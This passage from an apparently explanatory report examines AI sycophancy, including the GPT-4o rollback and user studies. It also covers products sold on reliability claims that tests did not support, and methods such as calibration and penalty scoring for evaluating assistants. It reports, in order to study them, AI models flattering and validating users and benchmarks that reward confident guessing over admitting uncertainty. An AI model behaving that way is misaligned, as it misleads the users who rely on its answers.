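Users complained about the flattery as soon as everyone had the update, even though it had done well in the A/B test. The test's average may have hidden a minority who strongly disliked the change, or compliments that pleased people at first may have grated with repetition. OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether either explanation is right. The correction came quickly because the fault was obvious. One user who asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea was told that it had potential. A slightly higher rate of mistakes about tenancy deposits would not have caused a similar outcry,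 because users would have had more trouble noticing it.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release. Problems such as hallucination, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. The company also promised to give testers' impressions more weight, let some users try new versions early and announce changes more openly. It planned to train on long-term satisfaction more than on immediate reactions, and to let users choose among several personalities.

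Commercial pressure continued. OpenAI had gone back to a March version of ChatGPT that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also described as too sycophantic, because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT that year. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporting cannot show how many of these crises would have happened without ChatGPT.

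In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less. Outside experts judged it safer, but some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Do users reward flattery?

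The GPT-4o episode shows that user feedback can favor a flattering model for a time. It doesn't establish that flattery generally helps a product succeed, and experiments on that question seem to have conflicting results.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that it does. The paper first shows that flattery is common. Eleven AI models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models found the writer not at fault in 51% of cases on average.

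In the next experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Half talked to a version instructed to treat their actions as justified, and the other half to one that treated them as unjustified. People who had the approving version rated the quality of its answers 9% higher. They also trusted its competence 8% more and its morals 9% more, and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. An experiment with written scenarios gave similar results.

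The approving version also made people more certain that they had been right and less willing to apologize or make amends. Yet participants used words like "objective" and "fair" about equally often for the approving and disapproving versions. Agreement can apparently increase people's trust even when they don't recognize it as flattery.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), a study of more ordinary decisions, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Each of its roughly 1,500 participants received ten tasks from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, estimating a tax bill or choosing how much to invest in shares. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or chatted for about three minutes with one of two versions of an AI. The baseline version imitated a normal consumer chatbot. The other was the same except for an added instruction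 to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning.

The baseline AI was already sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet the chats moved people away from their initial leanings, although 82% of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted something like the opposite. Among people who decided alone, the average choices of those leaning in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The baseline AI reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. It also improved accuracy on tasks that had a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann think that even a flattering AI raises points people had overlooked, and that these points influence people more than the flattery does.

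Extra sycophancy cancelled most of this effect. In the more sycophantic version, 77% of the arguments supported the user's leaning, and the gap shrank by only 0.03, which could be due to chance. So flattery did influence people, but at the level of a normal chatbot it was too weak to outweigh the useful content.

Users didn't reward the extra sycophancy either. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic AI 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, although the evidence for this difference is weak (p < 0.10). They were 5.6 points more likely to want it again if it ran on GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o. The two models differ in many ways, so we can't attribute the increase to accuracy alone, but the result suggests a company could gain more from a better model than from a more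 flattering one.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All raised more supporting arguments than opposing ones. About 65% were less sycophantic than the baseline AI, and sycophancy showed no significant upward trend after 2024. This counts against the fear that competition is making assistants more flattering. But the test covered only first replies to economic questions, so it might not have detected a change in how models respond to someone's marriage or business plan.

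### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared the flattering AI with. Cheng and colleagues compared it with an AI that told users they had behaved badly, which few companies would sell. Their flattering AI endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, so the experiment shows that people prefer something like today's assistants to a disapproving one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared something like today's assistants with a more flattering version, which is closer to the choice a company faces when it considers adding flattery.

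Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three public policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one without special instructions, one accuracy-first and two sycophantic. On a five-point scale, the version without special instructions averaged 4.26 for trust and 4.41 for satisfaction, while the accuracy-first version averaged 3.73 and 3.76. The sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from the one without special instructions on either measure, but with only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed small differences.

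Approval therefore seems to rise as an assistant becomes more agreeable and then level off. Conlon and Schwardmann say that existing models may already be close to the level of validation that users like best. On this view, HH went past that level and users objected. This would also explain why models have not become more sycophantic since 2024. We would expect the same stability whether companies were resisting the incentive to flatter or were already flattering users as much as it rewards.

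The subject of the conversation also matters, because people may badly want to have been right in a quarrel with a friend but have little pride at stake in a tax estimate. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed personal matters with three unlabeled AIs. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one. This result is harder to dismiss than that of Cheng and colleagues, because participants had tried all three AIs and the alternatives included a neutral one.

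People who chose the affirming AI tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice. So some users knew which quality they were choosing, and nearly half preferred something other than affirmation. A company could sell to both groups. Anderson and colleagues propose that AI companies should offer at least one widely accessible mode built for users' long-term well-being, which users could choose to switch on.

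The table sets the studies side by side.

| Study | Alternative to the flattering AI | Subject | What users preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | An AI that disapproved of the user's actions | A conflict in the user's own life | The flattering AI |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral AI and a challenging one | Personal advice | The flattering AI (54.6%) |
| Naveed and Fain | An ordinary assistant | Public policy | No clear difference |
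| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary assistant | Mostly economic decisions | The ordinary assistant, slightly |

The studies also measured harm differently. Cheng and colleagues asked people how right they felt and whether they intended to make amends. They had no group that thought about the conflict without an AI, so we can't tell how much the approving AI made people more stubborn and how much the disapproving one made them more contrite. Conlon and Schwardmann had such a group, and they recorded choices that often involved real money. Their finding that ordinary AI advice helps on average is therefore stronger evidence for the kinds of decision they tested. They accept that flattery may do more damage where people's identity or self-esteem is involved.

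Flattery can be hard to remove from a product even after it stops attracting new customers. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first instructions made the model much harder to talk out of a right answer, but lowered users' trust in it. An A/B test based on user ratings would probably reject that change, even though it made the assistant more reliable. The two results come from different tasks, so they do not show that anyone preferred a wrong answer. Users may also have trusted the accuracy-first version less because of how it disagreed, in which case a company could keep the accuracy and soften the tone. The experiment varied tone and agreement together, so their effects cannot be separated.

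OpenAI's plan to train on long-term satisfaction assumes that people tire of flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues tested something close to this assumption with 1,364 people over three weeks. Those who talked to the affirming AI every other day consistently found it more helpful than others found the neutral one, and they felt increasingly understood by it. They also became slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70). Three weeks of ratings would have favored the affirming AI at least as strongly as a single day's, and the company would have had no record of users' dealings with other people.

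## Products sold on reliability claims that tests did not support

Some companies state how reliable their products are, or choose names that imply reliability. Such claims are trust cues, like fluency or a friendly tone, but outsiders can check them against evidence. In the five cases below, researchers or public authorities checked the claim and found it false, misleading or doubtful.

### Legal research assistants from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters

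LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have long dominated legal research in the United States. LawNext's *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability* (2023) reports that LexisNexis opened its AI research assistant to all US customers that October, promising "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. A month later, Thomson Reuters launched AI-Assisted Research on its Westlaw database and said the tool avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. Both assistants search a legal database and use a language model to write an answer from the results. This reduces fabrication, but the search can still return the wrong documents, and the model can misinterpret relevant ones.

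In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 questions to these two products and to Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters assistant that draws only on guides by the company's lawyers. They registered the questions before testing, so they could not pick ones that a product had already got wrong. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted answers that avoided the question or cited nothing as incomplete.

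| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model that had no legal database to search. But many of their mistakes were hard to spot. Lexis+ AI, for example, stated a rule about searching cars and cited a real California decision that had overturned the rule. LexisNexis could still call such a citation hallucination-free because the case existed, but a lawyer who read the slogan would probably have expected the case to support the rule.

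Thomson Reuters disputed the first version of the study, published in May 2024 without results for its AI-Assisted Research. In the company's *AI on Trial*, Emily Colbert, a senior vice president, objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product, because Thomson Reuters had not built Ask Practical Law AI for research into cases and statutes. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) adds that the study quoted an executive's claim of "nearly zero" hallucinations without acknowledging that he meant AI-Assisted Research. Both objections were fair, but Magesh and colleagues point out that Thomson Reuters had refused them access to AI-Assisted Research three times.

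The company then provided access, and Colbert was confident that the results would be positive. AI-Assisted Research was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but also hallucinated about twice as often. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) reported the same range of hallucination rates, 17% to 33%, in the peer-reviewed version of the study.

Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled any disagreements.

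Both figures could be right. In the Stanford study, 42% of the product's answers were accurate and another 25% were incomplete but not false, so it avoided errors on 67% of the questions if we count only hallucinations as errors. The choice of questions could explain the rest of the gap. Magesh and colleagues chose challenging questions and say that their results do not estimate the error rate in everyday use. Only the seller knew what customers were asking, but if three-quarters of their questions were easy, and the product avoided errors on 97% of easy questions and 67% of hard ones, it would have avoided errors on about 90% overall.

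LexisNexis said its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). It also used the Stanford study as advertising. The main claim of its post *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* was that its product gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of its competitor's. This was true when the competitor was Ask Practical Law AI, but the two products hallucinated about equally often. In the same post, LexisNexis said it promised "not perfection" but only hallucination-free linked citations.

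The company has published posts by Wellen, one of its vice presidents, under two nearly identical titles, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations* and *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* (2024). The second title is safer for a seller because a test can disprove "hallucination-free" but not "trustworthy".

Colbert says that the home pages of both Thomson Reuters products have carried a warning since launch that the products could produce inaccuracies. Buyers could learn from this that mistakes happened, but not whether they affected 1% of answers or 33%. A large firm could have paid its lawyers to grade a sample of answers, but a small one would have struggled to afford it.

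Mike Dahn, who runs product management for Westlaw, defended the product in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024) by arguing that errors do little harm because lawyers have to read the cited cases anyway. He wrote that even with an error rate of 1%, lawyers would need to check every answer. This is a reasonable case for buying the assistant to find sources faster, but not for trusting its descriptions of them.

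Dahn also considered a wrong citation in an otherwise correct answer a low risk, because a lawyer who looks it up will notice the error. But two years later a colleague, Alexander (2026), wrote in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* that such a citation can be more dangerous than an invented case, because everything about it looks credible.

### Pieces Technologies' hospital summaries

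Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used the software, which had produced more than 5.4 million summaries for the company's clients.

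The Texas attorney general investigated Pieces and settled with it in 2024. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, an account by the law firm Kelley Drye, reports that the state found the company's advertised rate "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its rate accurately. The state's finding does not prove that the rate was false.

A hospital could hardly have verified the rate of severe errors itself. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000, it would have had to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would have taken 25,000 hours. The hospital could more easily have asked how Pieces measured the rate and which errors it counted as severe.

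The settlement requires Pieces either to explain clearly what its accuracy figures mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. It lasts five years, but the state can end it after one year if Pieces asks. According to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*, Pieces also agreed to make sure hospital staff know how far to rely on the software.

### Workado's AI detector

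Workado sells a program that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. According to the Federal Register (2025) notice of the case, the company claimed that the program was over 98% accurate across all types of AI-generated text. The company also said that the program had been trained on blogs, Wikipedia and essays.

In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found Workado's AI-text detector to be 53% accurate on general-purpose text, barely better than chance. Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, another party had built the underlying model and trained it on abstracts of scholarly articles, and Workado had never tested whether it worked as well on the ordinary prose that customers submitted.

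Unlike the hospitals, Workado's customers could have checked the claim in an afternoon. A teacher could have given the detector ten texts by people she knew and ten that she had generated with a chatbot. A detector that was right 98% of the time would make four or more mistakes in fewer than one in a thousand such tests, while one that was right 53% of the time would average about nine mistakes per test. In normal use, though, the teacher submits essays whose origin she doesn't know, so she never finds out when the detector is wrong, and it works like a credence good even though it is easy to test.

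The FTC approved a final order on August 28, 2025, barring Workado from making accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*.

### Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

The Tesla case concerns product names rather than a measured error rate. Tesla sells driver-assistance systems that still require a human driver to supervise the car. It was using the name "Autopilot" by 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" by 2016.

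California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, took action against Tesla in November 2023. After a five-day hearing in 2025, an administrative law judge found that product names including Autopilot misled drivers. The judge wrote that Tesla was following "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading consumers through deliberate ambiguity, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports that the department adopted the decision on December 16, 2025.

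Tesla argued, correctly, that the department had known about both names for years, but this has no bearing on what drivers thought the names meant. Buyers could learn from Tesla that they had to supervise the car, but it was harder to find out how often it would make a mistake. A driver might cover thousands of miles before meeting a situation that the system handles badly, and until then the car would seem to drive as well as the name suggested.

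The ruling does not establish how many drivers relied too much on the system because of what Tesla called it. In Dorsch and Deroy's experiment, people gave much the same answers whichever of two flattering labels was used for a car's AI, but neither label suggested that the car could drive itself.

The judge had recommended suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The California DMV permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing license and gave Tesla 60 days to correct its marketing. The agency's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and had earlier clarified that "Full Self-Driving" requires supervision. Associated Press' *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026) confirms that Tesla could sell cars without interruption.

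### Epic's sepsis predictor

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and treatment works best when it starts early. Epic, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals use the model.

Researchers often judge such a model by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. In outside tests of the first version of Epic's model, AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

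*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of five Epic models, including the company's sepsis model. The models performed worse in these tests than Epic had reported. Prediction models often do worse in new hospitals, where patients and record-keeping differ, so the gap does not show that Epic misreported its results.

Hospitals were well placed to discover the problem, because they had records of which past patients had developed sepsis. But many health systems adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. We therefore can't assume that expert buyers will protect everyone else by checking a product, even when they have the data.

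Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the main changes, including training the model on each hospital's own data and using a standard definition of sepsis. In the multicenter study of 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, the new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92.

The sepsis model still raised many false alarms. A model with a high AUC can do this because most patients don't have sepsis. Suppose 5 patients in 100 develop it, and the model flags 4 of them along with 14 of the other 95. Only 4 of its 18 alerts are then correct. A hospital that had seen only the AUC might be surprised by how often its nurses were responding to false alarms.

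### Who found the gaps, and whether sales suffered

Academic researchers exposed the problems with the legal assistants and Epic's model, and public authorities pursued the other three companies. How long this took had little to do with how hard the claims were to test. Experts had to grade hundreds of legal answers by hand, yet the Stanford results appeared about seven months after Lexis+ AI went on general sale. Any customer could have checked Workado's claims with a simple test, but the claims were online by October 2023 and the FTC's complaint came 18 months later. The name "Autopilot" had been in use for at least 11 years when California ruled against it.

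The three authorities required the companies to change their claims about their products or back them up, but took no products off the market. A misleading claim that brings in customers for 18 months may well be profitable, even after legal fees and bad publicity, if the seller then only has to withdraw it.

There are no public sales figures for the individual products, so it is unclear whether customers left. Thomson Reuters (2026) reported that revenue in its legal division rose 9% in the third quarter of 2026, to $788 million, so the Stanford study evidently did no lasting damage to the division as a whole. But lawyers also pay for the Westlaw database, which they need whatever they think of the assistant, and the company has since introduced newer AI products.

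These five cases came to light because somebody investigated. They show that companies sometimes sell products on claims that do not hold up, but not how often. Many false claims may go unnoticed, especially vague ones that nobody can test. On the other hand, researchers and regulators tend to look into bold claims that already seem suspicious, and a product that performs as advertised rarely makes the news. Estimating how common the problem is would require testing a random sample of products.

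### Selling on test results

LexisNexis evidently thought that a good result in an independent test would attract customers. So did Alexi, a smaller company that took part in Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a comparison of legal research products. Lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 questions without knowing which product or lawyer had written them. Alexi was accurate 80% of the time, the same as ChatGPT, and the other two legal products scored 79% and 81%. Lawyers working without AI scored 71%.

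These results are much better than those of 2024, but the questions were different and the sellers chose to take part. Vals AI also let companies withdraw before publication, so the published scores probably overstate how well the market as a whole performs. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and gave no reason. A third large company, vLex, withdrew, saying the test did not suit products like its own.

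Alexi (2025) advertised its result two days after the report came out and noted that many well-known competitors had not participated. A little-known company has more to gain from such a test than a famous one whose brand lawyers already trust. But Alexi did not say whether the result had brought in any customers, so the advertisement doesn't show that this sales strategy worked.

Thomson Reuters now publishes results from its own test. Alexander reports that experienced attorneys compared the company's newer assistant, CoCounsel Legal, with expert-written answers on 50 complex tasks, and judged the assistant's work stronger on nearly 40% of them. The announcement does not include how many of the assistant's other answers contained serious errors. A law firm choosing between Alexi and CoCounsel Legal would have results from two different tests, one run by a seller, and no figure covering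 both products.

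## Measuring reliability without rewarding presentation

A law firm comparing two AI assistants needs to give both the same test, one that neither can win by sounding better. To check the test, evaluators can submit a plain and a polished version of each answer, with the same claims in both. If the polished versions score higher, the test rewards presentation.

Public votes and satisfaction surveys would probably fail this check. Style control removes some of style's effect afterwards, but keeping style out of the grading altogether is safer. Before seeing any answers, evaluators can write a key that lists what a correct answer must contain. Someone then reduces each answer to a plain list of its claims, and graders compare that list with the key without knowing which product the answer came from.

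Using a language model as the grader is cheaper, but presentation can then affect the scores again. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that model graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

The test also needs enough questions. If the fluent assistant gets 88 of 100 right and the curt one gets 96, the difference is barely statistically significant. Evaluators would need about 1,100 questions per product to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between products that are right 96% and 98% of the time.

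### Calibration of the model and of its users

Some assistants state how sure they are of an answer, and a test can check these statements too. The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Evaluators group the answers by stated confidence and find the gap in each group between the stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

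ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |stated confidence − share correct|

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, states 90% confidence in each and gets 70 right. All the answers fall in one confidence group, so the calibration error is the gap between that group's confidence and its accuracy, or 20 percentage points. If the assistant gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, the second group has no gap and the average error across both groups falls to 10 points.

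A low calibration error does not make an assistant reliable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get every question wrong and still have a calibration error of zero if it gave each answer 0% confidence.

Well-calibrated confidence can also be useless. If the fluent assistant marks all 100 of its answers "88% sure" and 88 are right, its calibration error is zero, but the landlady can't tell which answers to check. Suppose it instead marks 80 answers "95% sure", of which 76 are right, and 20 answers "60% sure", of which 12 are right. Its calibration error is still zero, and she can take the 20 doubtful answers to a solicitor.

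A test should therefore also report how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues used a measure of this for people's confidence, on which guessing scores 50%. Marking every answer "88% sure" also scores 50% on that measure, while the two labels score 77%.

Training can make calibration worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

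Evaluators have to measure users' calibration separately from the model's, by asking people to estimate the chance that each answer is correct. Suppose an assistant assigns 70% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, but its fluent writing leads users to estimate a 90% chance that each is correct. The company could truthfully advertise that the model's calibration error is zero, even though its customers are overconfident by 20 points.

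### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for *abstention* (declining to answer or saying "I don't know"). Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students taking an exam with no penalty for mistakes. A guess might earn a point, so a student who wants the highest score should never leave a blank.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 30 and scores 70. The second answers them with confident guesses, gets 6 right by luck and 24 wrong, and scores 76. A developer who picks the model with the higher accuracy will release the second one.

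Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the grading instructions for the tenth, WildBench, suggest that "I don't know" might score lower than an answer with factual errors. Developers' own tests can therefore favor bluffing even before a model reaches users.

They propose a different rule, in which t is the confidence a model should have before it answers:

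| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Right | +1 |
| Wrong | −t/(1 − t) |
| "I don't know" | 0 |

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right is then worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should decline. A guess with an 80% chance is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, so it should answer. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. Some human exams have used similar penalties, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

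The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake does. In the earlier example, following right advice saved the landlady £50 and following wrong advice cost her £300. A wrong answer should therefore lose 6 points, which corresponds to a threshold of about 86%. The fluent assistant then scores 88 − 72 = 16 and the curt one scores 96 − 24 = 72, although their accuracy differs by only 8 percentage points.

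Nobody can set a separate threshold for every user. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. The exact threshold then matters less, and evaluators can test the same model at several.

The 2026 paper shows how much the scoring rule can change a comparison. It reports results for two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The last column is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

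| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if errors cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but GPT-5-mini moves ahead if each wrong answer loses even a tenth of a point. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the ordinary test came from declining to answer more often, not from having less knowledge. When the instructions said that mistakes carried no penalty, it guessed almost every time and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

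Kalai and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with a simple method for reducing mistakes. Each model answered every question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. This cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When questions came with a stated penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the same method raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models showed the same pattern.

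With stated penalties of 3 or 9 points and without such a method, all four models scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question. Newer models have replaced all four, but the arithmetic that favors guessing applies to any model that is sometimes unsure.

### A current benchmark that penalizes mistakes

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, which asks factual questions in a range of economically important fields. Its index rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and has no penalty for declining to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100, and zero means a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. This scoring rule is equivalent to setting t at 0.5.

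When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Models have evidently become much better at answering these questions, at declining when they don't know, or both.

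Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right, more than any other model, but did not come first on the index. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 22% and declined about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on at most 66%, so by the same formula it was wrong on at most about 12%.

A penalty of 1 point is mild. If each mistake lost 6 points, as in the landlady's case, the same answers would give Fable 5.1 a score of about −64. The model might decline more often if told about the higher penalty, which is the reason for stating penalties in the question.

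Kalai and colleagues worried that separate tests for hallucination would have little influence because the best-known rankings leave them out. At least one ranking now includes such a test. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to version 4.0 of its main index. The same revision removed three older tests, including MMLU-Pro, one of the nine tests that gave no credit for "I don't know".

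### Measuring what people do with advice

A model's score does not show what people do with its answers. The simplest measure of overreliance is the share of wrong answers people accept, and the simplest measure of underreliance is the share of right answers they reject. Both measures include cases in which the person already agreed with the assistant.

Raees and Papangelis describe a newer pair of measures that leaves those cases out:

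- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose the landlady answers 100 yes/no questions herself and then sees the assistant's answers. In 40 cases she was wrong and the assistant was right, and she switches in 30 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. In 10 cases she was right and the assistant was wrong, and she keeps her answer in 4 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 40%. Someone who switched at random three times in four would average 75% on the first measure and 25% on the second. The only evidence that she can tell good advice from bad is her extra 15 points of self-reliance, which could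 easily be luck with only 10 cases.

These measures require the person to answer first, which suits experiments better than ordinary use. The landlady usually asks the assistant because she has no answer of her own, and having to commit to one first might make her think harder than usual.

Raees and Papangelis found other problems in the 22 studies they reviewed. Twenty recruited lay people or paid online workers, often for tasks in which they had no expertise or stake. Seven used a simulated AI. Thirteen measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance, so a design that made people reject too much good advice could have looked successful. Most also tested brief encounters, although people may change how they rely on a system as they use it.

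The measures fit chatbots poorly because most of the studies asked people to accept or reject a single answer that was either right or wrong. A chatbot might correctly tell the landlady that she must return the deposit but give her the wrong deadline, and she might follow half of its advice. Raees and Papangelis found very little work on how to measure reliance in such cases.

### Too much trust, or trust in the wrong answers

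Judging reliance by results can also make a sensible decision look like a mistake. Suppose that when the landlady and the assistant disagree, the assistant is right 90% of the time, and she can't tell which cases are the exceptions. She should follow it every time, but the usual measures would count the 10% of cases where it is wrong as overreliance.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It considers only cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's, and defines the *reliance level* as the share of those cases in which the person follows the AI. It then measures how much a person loses by following the AI too often or too rarely, and how much by following it on the wrong questions.

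Suppose the landlady and the assistant disagree on 100 yes/no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The assistant is right on 90% of the 60 questions about statutes but only 30% of the 40 about local practice. She follows it on 55 of the statute questions and 15 of the local practice questions.

| Way of deciding | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always follow the assistant | 66 |
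| What the landlady does | 72 |
| Follow it 70 times, on the best-chosen questions | 78 |
| Follow it on all 60 statute questions and no others | 82 |

The *rational baseline* is to always follow the assistant, because that beats the 34 correct decisions that would come from always ignoring it. The *rational benchmark* is 82 correct decisions, the most anyone could expect from knowing the type of question. The landlady makes 10 fewer correct decisions than this benchmark.

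She loses 4 of those 10 by following the assistant 70 times instead of 60, which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*. She loses the other 6 because she sometimes ignores it on statutes and follows it on local practice, which they call *discrimination loss*. They divide each loss by the 16-decision difference between the baseline and the benchmark, which gives a reliance loss of 25% and a discrimination loss of 37.5%.

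The two losses need different remedies. A general warning to trust the assistant less could recover at most 6 decisions, and only if she stopped following it on all 15 local-practice questions while following it as often as before on the statute questions. If she instead ignored it on more of the statute questions, she would do worse than before. A label showing that the assistant is strong on statutes and weak on local practice could recover all 10 decisions.

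Guo and colleagues applied this method to the law-school admission questions in the experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who had suspected that explanations failed to help because they caused overreliance. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but they achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

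Companies should therefore try to help users tell which of an assistant's answers are likely to be wrong. The people in that experiment needed this help, and making every answer sound less trustworthy would have done little for them.

The method can also show when an experiment was unlikely to find a benefit from combining people with AI. In a study by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI that was much better at the task than they were. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by sometimes overruling it. Telling people how accurate the AI was led to less discrimination loss than highlighting the words behind its decision, and to about the same reliance loss.

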